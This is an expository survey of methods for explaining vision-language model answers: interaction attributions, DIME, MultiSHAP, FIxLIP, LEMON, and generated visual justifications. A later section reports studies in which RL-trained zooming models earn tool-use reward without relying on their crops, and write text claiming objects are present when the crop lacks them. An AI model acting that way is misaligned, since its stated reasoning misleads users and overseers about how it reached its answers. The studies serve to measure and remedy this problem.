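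The last column gives the Harsanyi dividend of the photo and the question together, the measure of joint effects mentioned earlier. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) applies this idea from game theory to neural networks by treating the input variables as players and the model's output as their reward. The dividend of a group $S$ is

$$I(S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|L|}\, v(L),$$

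where $v(L)$ is the output when only the inputs in $L$ are present. For the image and the text together this becomes

$$I(\{\text{image},\text{text}\}) = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{image}) - v(\text{text}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

Model A gives 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. Its other dividends are 0.1 for the image and 0.2 for the text, and together with the starting value of 0.1 they add up to 0.9. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the members of its group:

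$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}.$$

In A, the image and the text therefore each get half of the joint 0.5 on top of their own dividends, so the image gets 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 and the text gets 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45. In B there is no joint effect to share, so each input's value is its own dividend. VTRACE divides the joint effect between image and text in the same way.

Model C has a negative joint effect because its inputs partly duplicate each other, so the second adds less than it would alone. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, found such overlaps in a robot controlled by a multimodal model. They compared the value of inputs at different stages of 30 tasks, such as an early camera image and a later one. For pairs with a negative joint effect, the later input contributed about 3.3 times as much to success when they replaced the earlier one.

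Some methods report joint effects as a percentage. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) computes the image's effect, the text's effect and the joint effect from the same four combinations, and expresses each as a share of the sum of their absolute values. The joint share is 62.5 percent for A and 21 percent for C. A reader could mistake C's share for cooperation between the inputs, and the paper warns that absolute values hide whether an effect is positive or negative. InterSHAP gives a similar share for a whole model. *MSCR* (2026) uses InterSHAP to show that a new training method makes models rely more on combinations of modalities.

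The size of a joint effect also depends on how one measures the output. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.1 with neither input, 0.25 with either one alone and 0.5 with both. In probabilities, the joint effect is 0.1. But the odds go from 1:9 to 1:3 to 1:1, so each input triples them whether or not the other is present, and in log-odds the joint effect is zero. Many methods use log-odds or the model's raw scores, so their results can differ from those based on probabilities.

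### DIME: an additive part and a remainder

Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *DIME*, split a model $M$ into a part that treats the modalities separately and a part that needs both:

$$M(u,w) = a(u) + b(w) + c(u,w),$$

where $u$ is the photo and $w$ the question. The remainder $c$ must average to zero over all photos for any question, and over all questions for any photo. This condition makes the split unique. The additive part is

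$$a + b = \mathbb{E}_{u}M + \mathbb{E}_{w}M - \mathbb{E}_{u,w}M,$$

and whatever is left of the model's score is the joint part.

DIME pairs every photo in a sample with every question in it. Suppose the sample has two photos, a hot dog and a salad, and two questions, "Is this a healthy meal?" and "Is this food?". The model's raw score for the answer "no" is 3 for the hot dog with the health question and −1 for each of the other three pairs. The hot dog averages 1 over both questions, the health question averages 1 over both photos, and the overall average is 0. The additive part for the hot dog with the health question is therefore 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, and the joint part is 3 − 2 = 1.

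The Harsanyi dividend gives a different number for the same four scores. If the salad stands in for a missing photo and "Is this food?" for a missing question, the dividend is 3 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 4. Both numbers are valid, because the dividend compares the input with one fixed reference, while DIME compares it with an average over the sample. A joint effect therefore means little unless the explanation also states the baseline.

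DIME then applies LIME to each of the two parts, once for the image and once for the text, which gives four explanations. Lyu and colleagues illustrate this with LXMERT's answer "glass" to the question "What is the table made of?". Ordinary LIME highlighted parts of the table and a glass bottle. DIME's image-only explanation highlighted the bottle, a wine glass and the table, all of which suggest glass. Its explanation of the joint part highlighted only the table.

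Lyu and colleagues first tested DIME on a task with known causes. They trained a small network on pairs of random ten-number lists to predict whether the sum of all the numbers plus the products of numbers in matching positions was positive. The additive effects come from the sum and the joint effects from the products. Across 1,000 test cases, DIME's additive explanations correlated at about 0.98 with the correct values, and its joint explanations at about 0.95. Ordinary LIME mixed the two effects and correlated at 0.63 to 0.70 with each.

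DIME tested real models by changing the question while keeping the image the same. The image-only explanation hardly changed, but the joint explanation changed a lot, with an average cosine distance of 0.30 for MDETR, a model tested on simple geometric scenes, and 0.81 for LXMERT. The image-only part is by definition an average over questions, so changing the question mainly tests whether the sample was large enough. Its stability is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

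The joint explanations helped find errors. When asked about a dog's paws, LXMERT relied on a nearby cat that was also white. Lyu and colleagues counted 8 such mix-ups among 118 cases. In other cases, the question alone largely determined the answer. For example, the word "car" made the model more likely to answer "street" even when it didn't detect a street in the photo.

With $N$ examples in the sample, the split takes $N^2$ model runs, and LIME would have to repeat them for every altered copy of the input. DIME reduces the number of runs by storing the $N^2$ scores in a table. When LIME alters the photo, only the $N$ combinations that include it need new runs. With three modalities, the table would grow to $N^3$ entries, and the remainder would mix effects of two modalities with effects of all three. DIME also needs graded scores, and it often failed on a system that returned only its final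 answer because small changes to the input rarely changed that answer.

### Scoring pairs of patches and words

DIME highlights the regions and the words that take part in joint effects, but it does not link a particular region to a particular word. Wang and Wang (2025), in *MultiSHAP*, compute a matrix with one row for each image patch and one column for each word. An entry is the joint effect of patch $i$ and word $j$, averaged over different sets $S$ of other inputs that are present:

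$$\Phi_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_S\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)\bigr].$$

A positive entry means that the patch and the word contribute more together than separately. A negative entry can mean that they conflict or that they duplicate each other. The user can view the column for a single word, such as "healthy", as a heatmap.

How the sets $S$ are chosen determines which game-theory index the average estimates. The Shapley version gives every set size equal weight, while the Banzhaf version gives every set equal weight, so most of the weight falls on sets that contain about half the inputs. Wang and Wang describe sampling that balances the set sizes, but their published algorithm draws sets uniformly, which would give the Banzhaf version.

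Pairwise scores can hide the joint effects of larger groups, just as single scores hide those of pairs. Suppose "hot", "dog" and the sausage patch have a joint effect of 0.6 that needs all three. The Shapley version then adds 0.3 to the entry for the patch and "hot" and 0.3 to the entry for the patch and "dog". The matrix would look the same if each word had a separate joint effect of 0.3 with the patch.

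Wang and Wang applied the method to ViLT, a VQA model, with 49 patches and 128 sampled sets. The number of model runs grows with the product of patches, tokens and sets, so a question of eight tokens takes about 50,000 runs. One explanation took 70 seconds on a laptop, or 17.5 seconds with 32 sets.

When ViLT correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?", patches showing the brown dog had positive entries in the matrix and patches showing the white dog had negative ones. When the model got the colour of a white bottle top in a fridge wrong, colourful objects elsewhere in the fridge had strong positive entries. Positive joint effects can therefore support a wrong answer, and negative ones can support a right answer.

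Wang and Wang also summarise each matrix by the share of its total strength that comes from positive entries. This share averaged 0.515 for ViLT on everyday photos and 0.517 for a model that diagnoses rare diseases from faces, although ViLT was right 75 percent of the time and the diagnostic model 63 percent. Random numbers scattered evenly around zero would give about 0.5, so these averages are hard to interpret without a control. The share differed more between diseases. It was 0.61 for the syndrome with the most distinctive facial features and 0.54 for the one with the least, but Wang and Wang compared only three syndromes.

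### Weighted Banzhaf interactions

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, explain the matching scores of models such as CLIP. Their method, FIxLIP, looks for a simple formula that reproduces the model's score for any set $M$ of visible patches and words:

$$\hat{v}(M) = e_0 + \sum_{i\in M} e_i + \sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M} e_{ij}.$$

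Each $e_i$ is the effect of a single token, and each $e_{ij}$ is the effect of a pair, which can also be two words or two patches. FIxLIP chooses these values to minimise the squared error over randomly masked inputs, where each token stays visible with probability $p$. A typical masked input loses half of its tokens at $p=0.5$ but only 30 percent at $p=0.7$, so it looks more like a normal image and caption at the higher value.

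CLIP processes images and text separately before comparing them, so each encoder output can be reused in many pairs. A thousand masked images and a thousand masked captions take 2,000 encoder runs but form a million pairs, and comparing two outputs takes little computation. With this shortcut, Baniecki and colleagues used about 2.1 million scores per explanation. A version based on Shapley interactions, which can't use the shortcut, used about 131,000 in similar time. The shortcut made the model runs more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about 5 times faster. It would not work for a chatbot, which processes the image and the question together.

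Baniecki and colleagues tested the explanations by combining four pictures into one image and giving CLIP a text that named one to four of the objects. An explanation scores well if it links each word positively to its own picture and negatively to the others. An explanation with random scores would get 0.25.

| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
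| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| XCLIP (pairs across modalities only) | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, $p=0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Methods that produce a single heatmap cannot do well here when the text names several objects, because every word shares the same heatmap. This shows a limit of the format and does not prove that the scores are wrong. XCLIP, an earlier method that scores only pairs of a patch and a word, had the best results with two or more objects. But it did poorly in deletion and insertion tests, which check how well an explanation predicts changes in the model's score. This is probably because it ignores single tokens and pairs within a modality.

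For one captioned photo, the strongest link FIxLIP found was between the token "doll" and an image patch showing the word "dollar". A heatmap might have highlighted the same patch, but it would not have shown which word the patch supported.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of tokens. An image of 196 patches with 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs, so on larger inputs Baniecki and colleagues first select the tokens with the strongest individual effects. Keeping 72 of them leaves 2,556 pairs. This selection could drop a pair with a large joint effect if its members have weak individual effects.

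### The price of measuring joint effects

Qin, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, go in the opposite direction and leave joint effects out. Like LIME, their method fits one linear model to altered copies of the input. It includes regions and words together and adds two penalties, one that favours dropping unimportant features and one that favours dropping whole modalities. The result has a share for each modality and a score for each feature. They compared LEMON with DIME and with MM-SHAP, which measures the contribution of each modality by Shapley values, on questions from a standard VQA dataset:

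| Model explained | Method | Effect of deletion (higher is better) | Agreement between runs | Model runs | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | DIME | 1.28 | 0.92 | 180,857 | 61.3 |
| CLIP | MM-SHAP | 0.76 | 0.72 | 96,030 | 9.8 |
| CLIP | LEMON | 1.10 | 0.68 | 2,714 | 7.5 |
| LXMERT | DIME | 1.41 | 0.55 | 263,610 | 42.6 |
| LXMERT | MM-SHAP | 0.99 | 0.69 | 103,622 | 30.7 |
| LXMERT | LEMON | 1.37 | 0.60 | 5,126 | 20.6 |

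LEMON needed 20 to 67 times fewer model runs than the other two and came close to DIME in the deletion test. But on CLIP, the deletion results varied so much between questions that the standard deviations were more than twice the averages. LEMON's rankings on CLIP also changed more from run to run than DIME's.

In the earlier example, a linear model fitted to the four combinations with equal weights and no penalties gives A and B the same scores, 0.35 for the image and 0.45 for the text. It fits B perfectly but misses each of A's four outputs by 0.125. A method of this kind could therefore warn readers about joint effects by reporting its error next to the scores.

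Another way to save time is to train a network to predict the scores. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) introduces Seq2SHAP, which learns from examples computed in advance to predict a Shapley value for every token of a new input. It measures errors on image and text tokens separately during training, because there are usually so many more image tokens that errors on the words would otherwise hardly count. Seq2SHAP still predicts Shapley values, so its scores divide joint effects in the same way.

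### Agarwal's case against separate explanations

Agarwal (2025), in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI*, argues that researchers should stop relying on explanations that treat each modality in isolation. In the main example, a model reads a chest X-ray and a patient's notes and diagnoses pneumonia, although a clinician sees no sign of it in the X-ray. The model relied on the notes and ignored the image. A heatmap still highlights areas of the lungs, because each map has its own colour scale and some part of it always stands out. A separate text explanation highlights phrases such as "common cold". Both look medically sensible, and together they wrongly suggest that the model checked the X-ray against the notes.

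Agarwal proposes three requirements for better explanations. The first, Granger modality influence, concerns what happens when a neutral reference, such as a blank image, replaces modality $m$. If $\Delta f_m$ is the change in the model's output and $\Delta E_m$ the change in the explanation for that modality, there should be constants $\alpha_m > 0$ and $\beta_m \ge 0$ for which

$$\Delta E_m \ge \alpha_m\,\Delta f_m - \beta_m.$$

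An explanation that stays the same when the output collapses would violate this.

Synergistic faithfulness applies the earlier tests of sufficiency and comprehensiveness to each modality, by keeping only its highlighted parts or removing only those:

$$|f(x)-f(x_m^{\text{keep}})| \le \epsilon_m^{\text{keep}}, \qquad |f(x)-f(x_m^{\text{remove}})| \ge \epsilon_m^{\text{remove}}.$$

Unified stability limits how much an explanation may change when the input changes slightly. A small disturbance $\eta_m$ in one modality should have little effect on the explanation $E_n$ for another:

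$$\lVert E_n(x \text{ with } x_m+\eta_m) - E_n(x)\rVert \le L_{n,m}\lVert\eta_m\rVert.$$

A similar condition applies to changes within a modality that preserve its meaning. Agarwal gives the example of a photo of a dog next to a bicycle. After a tiny change to the image, the model wrote the same caption, but the explanation ranked the concept "memes" above "puppy".

The requirements don't fully match the argument. In the X-ray example, removing the image leaves the output unchanged, so $\Delta f_m$ is zero. The inequality then requires only that $\Delta E_m$ be at least $-\beta_m$, which is always true. Agarwal writes that the explanation should also stay nearly unchanged in this case, but ensuring that would require an upper limit on $\Delta E_m$, and the formula has none.

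Removing one modality also can't distinguish an ignored input from a redundant one, as with the sausage and the bun. If the X-ray and the notes are each enough for the diagnosis, removing the X-ray changes nothing, even though the model can use it. Synergistic faithfulness has a similar gap, despite its name, because it tests one modality at a time. If the required change is no more than 0.35, an explanation that highlights the whole photo and the whole question would pass for both model A and model B, even if it didn't show that the inputs work together in one model and separately in the other.

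### When separate scores are enough

The X-ray example is a good argument against maps with separate colour scales, but it doesn't show that every explanation needs joint effects. If the model gives pneumonia a probability of 0.1 without any input or with the X-ray alone, and 0.9 with the notes alone or with both, the Shapley values are 0 for the X-ray and 0.8 for the notes, which is enough to identify the shortcut. LEMON gives this kind of information for a real model that diagnoses chest conditions. Over 24 predictions, it attributed on average 68 percent of the weight to the X-ray, 26 percent to the clinical text and 6 percent to measurements such as vital signs.

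Separate scores on a common scale are also sufficient if the joint effect is close to zero, as in model B. A developer can check this for the modalities as a whole with four model runs: both inputs, each one alone, and neither. A full matrix takes tens of thousands of runs. A heatmap alone can be enough for a narrower purpose, such as finding which part of the photo mattered given a particular question.

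Joint effects matter when someone wants to predict what the model will do without one of its inputs, as with the three models in the table, or when a question mentions several objects and the user needs to know which word goes with which region. They can be large in VQA. On the geometric scenes, where questions depend on the picture by design, DIME's weights for image regions were more than four times as large in the joint part as in the image-only part.

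### Inputs the model never met

All these methods depend on the model's output when part of its input is missing, but models usually have no way to represent missing input. MultiSHAP replaces patches with zeros and words with a mask token, so many of its test inputs are photos with many patches blanked out, paired with incomplete questions. A joint effect is especially sensitive to how the model handles such inputs, because it combines four outputs, at least three of which come from altered inputs. Suppose model B handles empty questions poorly, and its output for the image alone drops from 0.45 to 0.35. The joint effect is then 0.9 − 0.35 − 0.55 + 0.1 = 0.1, even though the model treats complete inputs as before.

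DIME avoids blanks, at least when it splits the model, by using real photos and real questions. But it pairs them at random, so a question about the colour of a bus may be paired with a photo of a kitchen. The model has rarely processed such pairs, so its scores for them may be arbitrary. *Which Modality Decides?* searches for suitable reference inputs instead of using blanks, but it also runs mixed pairs without checking that they make sense together, and its results depend on the search method.

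Developers can raise FIxLIP's parameter $p$ to keep masked inputs closer to normal ones. In the deletion tests, $p=0.7$ gave better results when up to half of the input was missing, and $p=0.3$ did when more was missing. The explanation is therefore most accurate for the amount of masking used to compute it. The higher value seems better for a complete photo and question, but it is less informative about what the model would do with very little input.

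### How many joint effects there are

Twenty inputs form more than a million groups, each of which could have its own joint effect, and a list that long would be useless to a reader. A series of studies suggests that most of these effects are negligible. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) gives a mathematical argument that well-trained networks usually depend on a small number of Harsanyi dividends, which together reproduce the output with little error. Earlier experiments had found the same pattern in various networks and tasks.

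*Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) interprets each dividend as an AND relation, meaning the effect occurs only if all inputs in the group are present. In model A, the 0.5 disappears if either the photo or the question is missing. The paper separates a few salient groups from many with effects near zero.

These findings make it plausible that a short list of joint effects could explain a multimodal answer. The list could include effects of three or more inputs, which a matrix of pairs would not show separately. Finding the right groups still takes many runs on masked inputs, with the problems just described. The groups may also be hard to understand. For example, one could consist of the sausage, the word "healthy" and a corner of the tablecloth. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) reports that salient groups often recur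 in other examples of the same category and in other networks, but acknowledges that no theory guarantees they match human concepts.

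## Explanations that pair a written reason with image regions

Other multi-modal explanations pair a written reason with a marked region showing the part of the photo that the reason refers to. But the reason and the region can match each other perfectly even if neither reflects how the model computed its answer.

### The pointing and justification model

Park and colleagues call their system the Pointing and Justification model. For the photo of the hot dog and the question "Is this a healthy meal?", it works like this:

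1. An image network turns the photo into a grid of 14 by 14 cells, with 2,048 numbers per cell. Another network condenses the question into a single list of numbers.
2. The answering network combines the two and computes an attention map, which sets how heavily each cell counts. It adds up the cells with these weights, combines the sum with the question again and picks one of 3,000 possible answers, here "no".
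3. The explanation network turns the answer into a list of numbers as well, and multiplies it with the combined photo and question from step 2.
4. From the result it computes a second attention map, which is the one the user sees.
5. It adds up the cells of the photo again, this time with the weights of the second map, and multiplies the sum by the question and the answer. A further network writes the sentence from this product, one word at a time.

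Leaving out constants, the input to the sentence writer is

$$x = \Bigl(W\sum_{n}\alpha_n v_n\Bigr)\odot (Uq)\odot a,$$

where $v_n$ holds the numbers for cell $n$, $\alpha_n$ is that cell's weight in the second map, $q$ and $a$ stand for the question and the answer, $W$ and $U$ are learned tables, and $\odot$ multiplies lists number by number.

The sentence and the map usually fit together because a cell with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to $x$. But the sum in step 5 starts from the whole grid again, so the writer can describe a region that the answering network gave hardly any weight. If the first map had been on the napkin and the second on the sausage, the user would see a highlighted sausage and read about a hot dog, with no way of knowing that the answering network had focused on the napkin.

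### What the pairing added

Park and colleagues collected two datasets to train and test the system. VQA-X has 41,817 written reasons for 32,886 question-answer pairs about 28,180 images. It leaves out questions such as what colour a banana is, because people find the answers hard to justify. It includes pairs of similar photos for which the same question has different answers, so a stock reason for that type of question will be wrong for one of them. ACT-X has 54,090 reasons for 18,030 photos of people doing 397 different activities. Annotators explained how they could tell what the person was doing, in at least ten words and without naming the activity. For each dataset, people also supplied 6,000 outlines of the visual evidence. The system never trained on these outlines and learned where to point only because a good map made the human reasons easier to reproduce.

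The table compares three versions of the system, all of which received the correct answer. BLEU-4 measures how many word sequences a sentence shares with human reasons. The other columns give the proportion of sentences that at least two of three judges found as good as or better than a human reason.

| Version | VQA-X, BLEU-4 | VQA-X, judges | ACT-X, BLEU-4 | ACT-X, judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
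| Map and sentence, trained on image descriptions | 6.1 | 34.5% | 6.9 | 22.9% |
| Sentence only, trained on reasons | 18.0 | 40.1% | 16.9 | 21.4% |
| Map and sentence, trained on reasons | 19.8 | 45.1% | 24.5 | 38.2% |

The map improved the written explanations, especially for activities. The gain shrank when the text generator used the system's own answers. On ACT-X, the lead in BLEU-4 fell from 7.6 points to 3.4.

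Writing sentences also seemed to improve the pointing. Park and colleagues ranked the cells of each map by brightness and correlated the ranking with the human outlines. The correlation for the answering network's own map was 0.22 on VQA-X and 0.01 on ACT-X, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 for the explanation map. They count this as an advantage of multi-modal explanation, but it is evidence against the explanation map's faithfulness. The answering network's map set the weights that went into the answer, and the explanation map is closer to the human outlines because it departs from those weights. On ACT-X, an accurate map of the weights would have had almost no correlation with what people marked.

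In a last experiment, people saw the photo, the question, the correct answer and an explanation, and guessed whether the system had answered correctly. On VQA-X they were right 57.5 percent of the time without an explanation, 61.5 percent with the sentence-only version and 70 percent with map and sentence. They did not see the system's answer, but an explanation can reveal it. If the correct answer is "no" and the sentence gives a reason for "yes", people can infer that the system said "yes". The result shows that the explanations fit the system's answers, but an explanation can fit an answer without reflecting how the system reached it.

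### Restricting the writer to what the answer used

Wu and Mooney (2018), in *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, objected that such a system justifies its answers after the fact, and they tried to limit what the explanation generator could draw on. Their system first outlines up to 80 objects in the photo. The answering network weights these objects to answer the question, then passes the weighted objects to the explanation generator. This makes it hard for the generator to use an object that played no part in the answer.

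They also filtered the human reasons used for training. For each reason they ran Grad-CAM twice, once on the score of the answer and once on the probability of the reason. Each run gives a list with one score per object, and they compared the two lists:

$$S(y) = \cos\bigl(g(s_{\text{answer}}),\; g(\log p(y))\bigr).$$

Here $g$ is Grad-CAM, $s_{\text{answer}}$ is the score of the answer and $y$ is the reason. The cosine is 1 if the lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. Training excluded reasons that scored below 0.3. For a photo of a surfer, it kept a reason that depended mostly on the man but excluded one that depended mostly on the waves. Late in training, about 30 percent of the human reasons had no clear connection to the objects behind the answer. Wu and Mooney leave open whether people had named things the network did not use or the model that generates reasons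 had failed to learn which words go with which objects.

Finally, the system links nouns in the sentence to objects in the photo and gives each pair the same colour. It links a noun only if a learned switch attributes the word mainly to the photo and one object received enough attention while the system was writing that word.

The filter increased agreement between the Grad-CAM lists, as Wu and Mooney intended. Average agreement was 0.38 with randomly chosen training reasons, 0.45 with the same number of filtered ones, and 0.56 when they also trained the writer to increase agreement directly. That last step optimises the same measure used to evaluate it. On LIME, a more independent check, the match between linked and influential objects rose from 0.60 to 0.71 when LIME could use two objects. This score gives partial credit for objects that merely resemble the influential ones, and Wu and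 Mooney do not report the score for randomly linked objects, so the improvement is more informative than the scores themselves.

Filtering did not make the written explanations worse. With filtering, Wu and Mooney's model had a BLEU-4 score of 25.1, compared with 19.5 for Park and colleagues' system, but it already scored 24.4 without filtering.

The text can still describe things the answer did not depend on. The system linked an average of only 1.6 words per explanation, while the human reasons in VQA-X are about nine words long. Much of the unlinked text is grammar, but it also includes words like "riding" or "healthy", which often express the actual reason. A correct link also doesn't show which property of an object mattered. If the answering network relied on the sausage's colour, a sentence about processed meat would give the wrong reason even though it was linked to the right object.

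### Coherence without a view of the model

Other designs compare the outputs with each other or with the image. Wu and Mooney describe a system that drafts several sentences and discards those whose contents it can't find in the image. This removes invented details but keeps any true statement about the image, even an irrelevant one.

*Robust Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) argues that answers and written reasons often do not match. Its collaborative correlated module evaluates the answer and the reason together, and training pushes the system towards matching pairs. Because the module compares one text with another, the written reason can still name something the model did not use. Such training may make unfaithful reasons harder to catch, because a mismatch between reason and answer is one of the few warning signs a user can see.

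*VALE* (Natarajan and Nambiar, 2024) uses ready-made tools to explain an image classifier's prediction after the classifier has run. SHAP finds the point in the image that contributed most to the predicted label. Segment Anything, a network that outlines the object at a given point, then cuts out the object at that point. LLaVA, a multimodal model, receives the cut-out and a prompt to explain the object, which includes the predicted label.

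LLaVA's only information about the classifier is the label and the cut-out, so the classifier constrains the text less in this design than in any of the others. One of Natarajan and Nambiar's classifiers sorts sonar images into planes, ships and bare seafloor. It labelled one image as a plane, and LLaVA described a small plane that seemed to be made of wood. Nothing suggests that wood played any part in the classification. When they told LLaVA that the image came from sonar, its description became more cautious, though the classifier had not changed.

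Their scores do not show whether the explanations are accurate. Adding the label "bald eagle" to the request raised LLaVA's BLEU score for one photo from 0.16 to 0.27, but a description written to fit the label would raise the score whether or not it was accurate. For a sonar image of a ship, the better request raised the score from 0.06 to 0.27, but the human reference shares a 17-word passage with LLaVA's description, so the two are almost certainly not independent.

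Another problem can arise earlier in the process, when developers judge SHAP's output. When SHAP was limited to a small number of model runs, its top point fell on the background, and Natarajan and Nambiar treated this as a failure of SHAP. It may well have been. But for the wolf classifier that had learned to detect snow, the background is the correct answer, and a developer who keeps adjusting the explainer until it points at the animal will hide the classifier's fault.

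### Crops as part of the reasoning

In all of these systems the region and the sentence come after the answer. Multimodal models can also look at parts of a photo before they answer, an approach that OpenAI's o3 popularised in 2025. The model writes some text, requests a region by giving the coordinates of a box, receives an enlarged crop as additional visual tokens, and continues writing. The output is a sequence

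$$(T_0,V_0),\,(T_1,V_1),\,\dots,\,(T_t,V_t),\,A,$$

where each $T$ is a piece of text, each $V$ a crop and $A$ the answer. Asked whether there is mustard on the hot dog, the model might zoom in on the bun, write that there is a yellow line along the sausage, and answer "yes". Unlike Park and colleagues' second map, the crop is part of the input when the model writes its answer, so it can influence that answer.

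Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, tested whether it does. They used DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, two models that learned to use a zoom tool through reinforcement learning. The questions came from V\* Bench and HR-Bench, which ask about small details in large images. Liu and colleagues corrupted the reasoning in two ways:

- **Crops.** They kept the text and replaced each crop with one from a randomly shifted and resized box. The area shared by the old and new boxes was less than a tenth of the area they covered together.
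- **Text.** They kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert one mistake that bears on the question, such as a wrong colour taken from the answer options, and repeat it wherever the text mentioned that detail.

The model then gave its answer. The last two columns show the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy before | Wrong text | Wrong crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | V\* | 89.00% | −13.09 | −1.05 |
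| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 4K | 76.25% | −13.25 | −0.75 |
| DeepEyes | HR-Bench 8K | 70.75% | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | V\* | 87.43% | −8.20 | −1.64 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 4K | 76.06% | −4.51 | −0.14 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | HR-Bench 8K | 73.72% | −3.16 | −0.55 |

All six changes caused by wrong text were statistically significant, but none of the changes caused by wrong crops were. Replacing the crops with random noise or masking the relevant object in them had equally little effect.

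The comparison is somewhat biased against the crops. Wrong text pushes the model towards a particular wrong option, while a wrong crop only withholds information, and the model still has the full photo. Liu and colleagues also hold the text fixed when they define the effect of the crops. If the model had looked at the right crop and written "the line is yellow", that sentence would presumably still be there after the crop was swapped. The test would then miss any influence the crop had through the text.

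A simpler comparison avoids both problems. In *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the models with and without the zoom tool. DeepEyes, Pixel-Reasoner and a third model, CodeV, used the tool on more than 94 percent of questions, but it raised their accuracy by at most 3 points, and DeepEyes did worse with it on V\*. The crops therefore added little to accuracy, whatever route their information might take.

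The crops were often poor evidence for a reader too. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the crops supported the model's answer, and whether it could answer correctly from the crops alone. On V\*, DeepEyes' crops supported the answer in 50 percent of cases and were enough to answer correctly in 59 percent. For Pixel-Reasoner, the figures were 26 and 41 percent. Yet both models answered almost nine out of ten questions correctly. GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human annotators about 90 percent of the time.

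### Rewarding better crops

Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the training reward, which encourages correct answers, the right format and use of the tool, but does not depend on what the crops show. A model that crops the napkin and answers correctly from the full photo still gets the full reward. To test this explanation, they trained the same starting model with different rewards. The crops were sufficient in 29 percent of V\* cases when the reward covered only correct answers and format, but in only 8 percent with Pixel-Reasoner's reward, which adds a bonus for using the tool.

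Their remedy is a bonus for crops that are both sufficient and small:

$$r = r_{\text{acc}} + r_{\text{format}} + \alpha\, r_s\, r_m, \qquad r_m = \frac{\bar{I}}{I}.$$

The first two terms reward correct answers and the right format. The term $r_s$ is 1 if a second, larger model can answer the question correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. $I$ is the number of visual tokens the crops added, and $\bar{I}$ is the average over several attempts at the same question. Liu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5. If the attempts added 200 tokens on average and one of them added 100, its $r_m$ would be 2, and its bonus would be 1 if the crops were sufficient. Without $r_m$, the model learned to select two crops that each covered the entire photo.

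With the full reward, the crops on V\* supported the answer in 61 percent of cases and were sufficient in 76 percent. Accuracy was 91.1 percent, compared with 85.9 percent for Pixel-Reasoner. Training rewarded sufficiency almost directly, so the corruption test is more informative. Wrong crops now lowered accuracy on V\* by 3.7 points, which is statistically significant but only about seven of its 191 questions. The average losses of 0.6 and 1.7 points on HR-Bench were not significant. Wrong text lowered accuracy by about 17 points or more on every benchmark. The remedy therefore gave readers much better crops but made the model only slightly more dependent on them. Liu and colleagues found no steady relationship between crop quality and accuracy across the models they compared.

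### Text that contradicts the crop

On V\*, Zhao and colleagues replaced the first crop with either one centred on the object in question or a random one that did not contain it. They then let the model continue writing and checked whether it reported the object correctly in the next piece of text.

| Model | Object visible, text denies it | Object absent, text reports it | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
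| DeepEyes | 1.6% | 98.8% | 50.0% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 2.3% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| CodeV | 87.9% | 0.7% | 55.2% |
| FaithTWI | 8.7% | 2.2% | 94.5% |

DeepEyes generated text reporting that the object was visible almost regardless of the crop, so it was right half the time. CodeV did nearly the opposite. Its training had explicitly rewarded zooming in on the right object, which casts doubt on the view that better crops are the solution. A model can evidently learn where to zoom in without learning to report what is there. Zhao and colleagues did not run this test on Liu and colleagues' improved model.

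They suspect the training questions are the cause. If the model can answer a question from the full photo, training does not penalize it for a false statement about the crop. When they repeated DeepEyes' training, its accuracy on V\* without the tool rose from 71.9 to 83.3 percent. Over the same period, the model went from reporting the object in 52 percent of the crops that lacked it to reporting it in 100 percent.

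FaithTWI, the last model in the table, is their remedy. They first trained the model on 1,000 worked examples, some of which showed how to recover from a zoom that missed. For the next stage, they generated 13,000 questions about small objects and repeatedly selected those for which the correct crop improved the current model's accuracy. An extra reward favoured answering directly when zooming was unnecessary. The finished model benefited from the tool, which raised its accuracy on HR-Bench 8K from 71.5 to 77.3 percent.

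The ablations only partly support their diagnosis. A version without the selection and the extra reward still reported the object correctly in 91.9 percent of crops. A version with both but without the worked examples did so in only 51.9 percent, hardly better than DeepEyes. Questions that require zooming were evidently not enough, and the examples of accurate reporting seem to have been essential. FaithTWI also did worse on crops it chose itself. When those crops missed the object, its text still reported the object 18 percent of the time.

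All four models in the table started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is small by current standards. The error rates may be quite different in the large commercial models that most people use.

### What agreement between region and sentence proves

If the image region and the sentence agree, the sentence is probably true of the photo, and a reader can check it. For example, DeepEyes' text about a missing object might look convincing on its own, but anyone who opens the crop can see that it is false.

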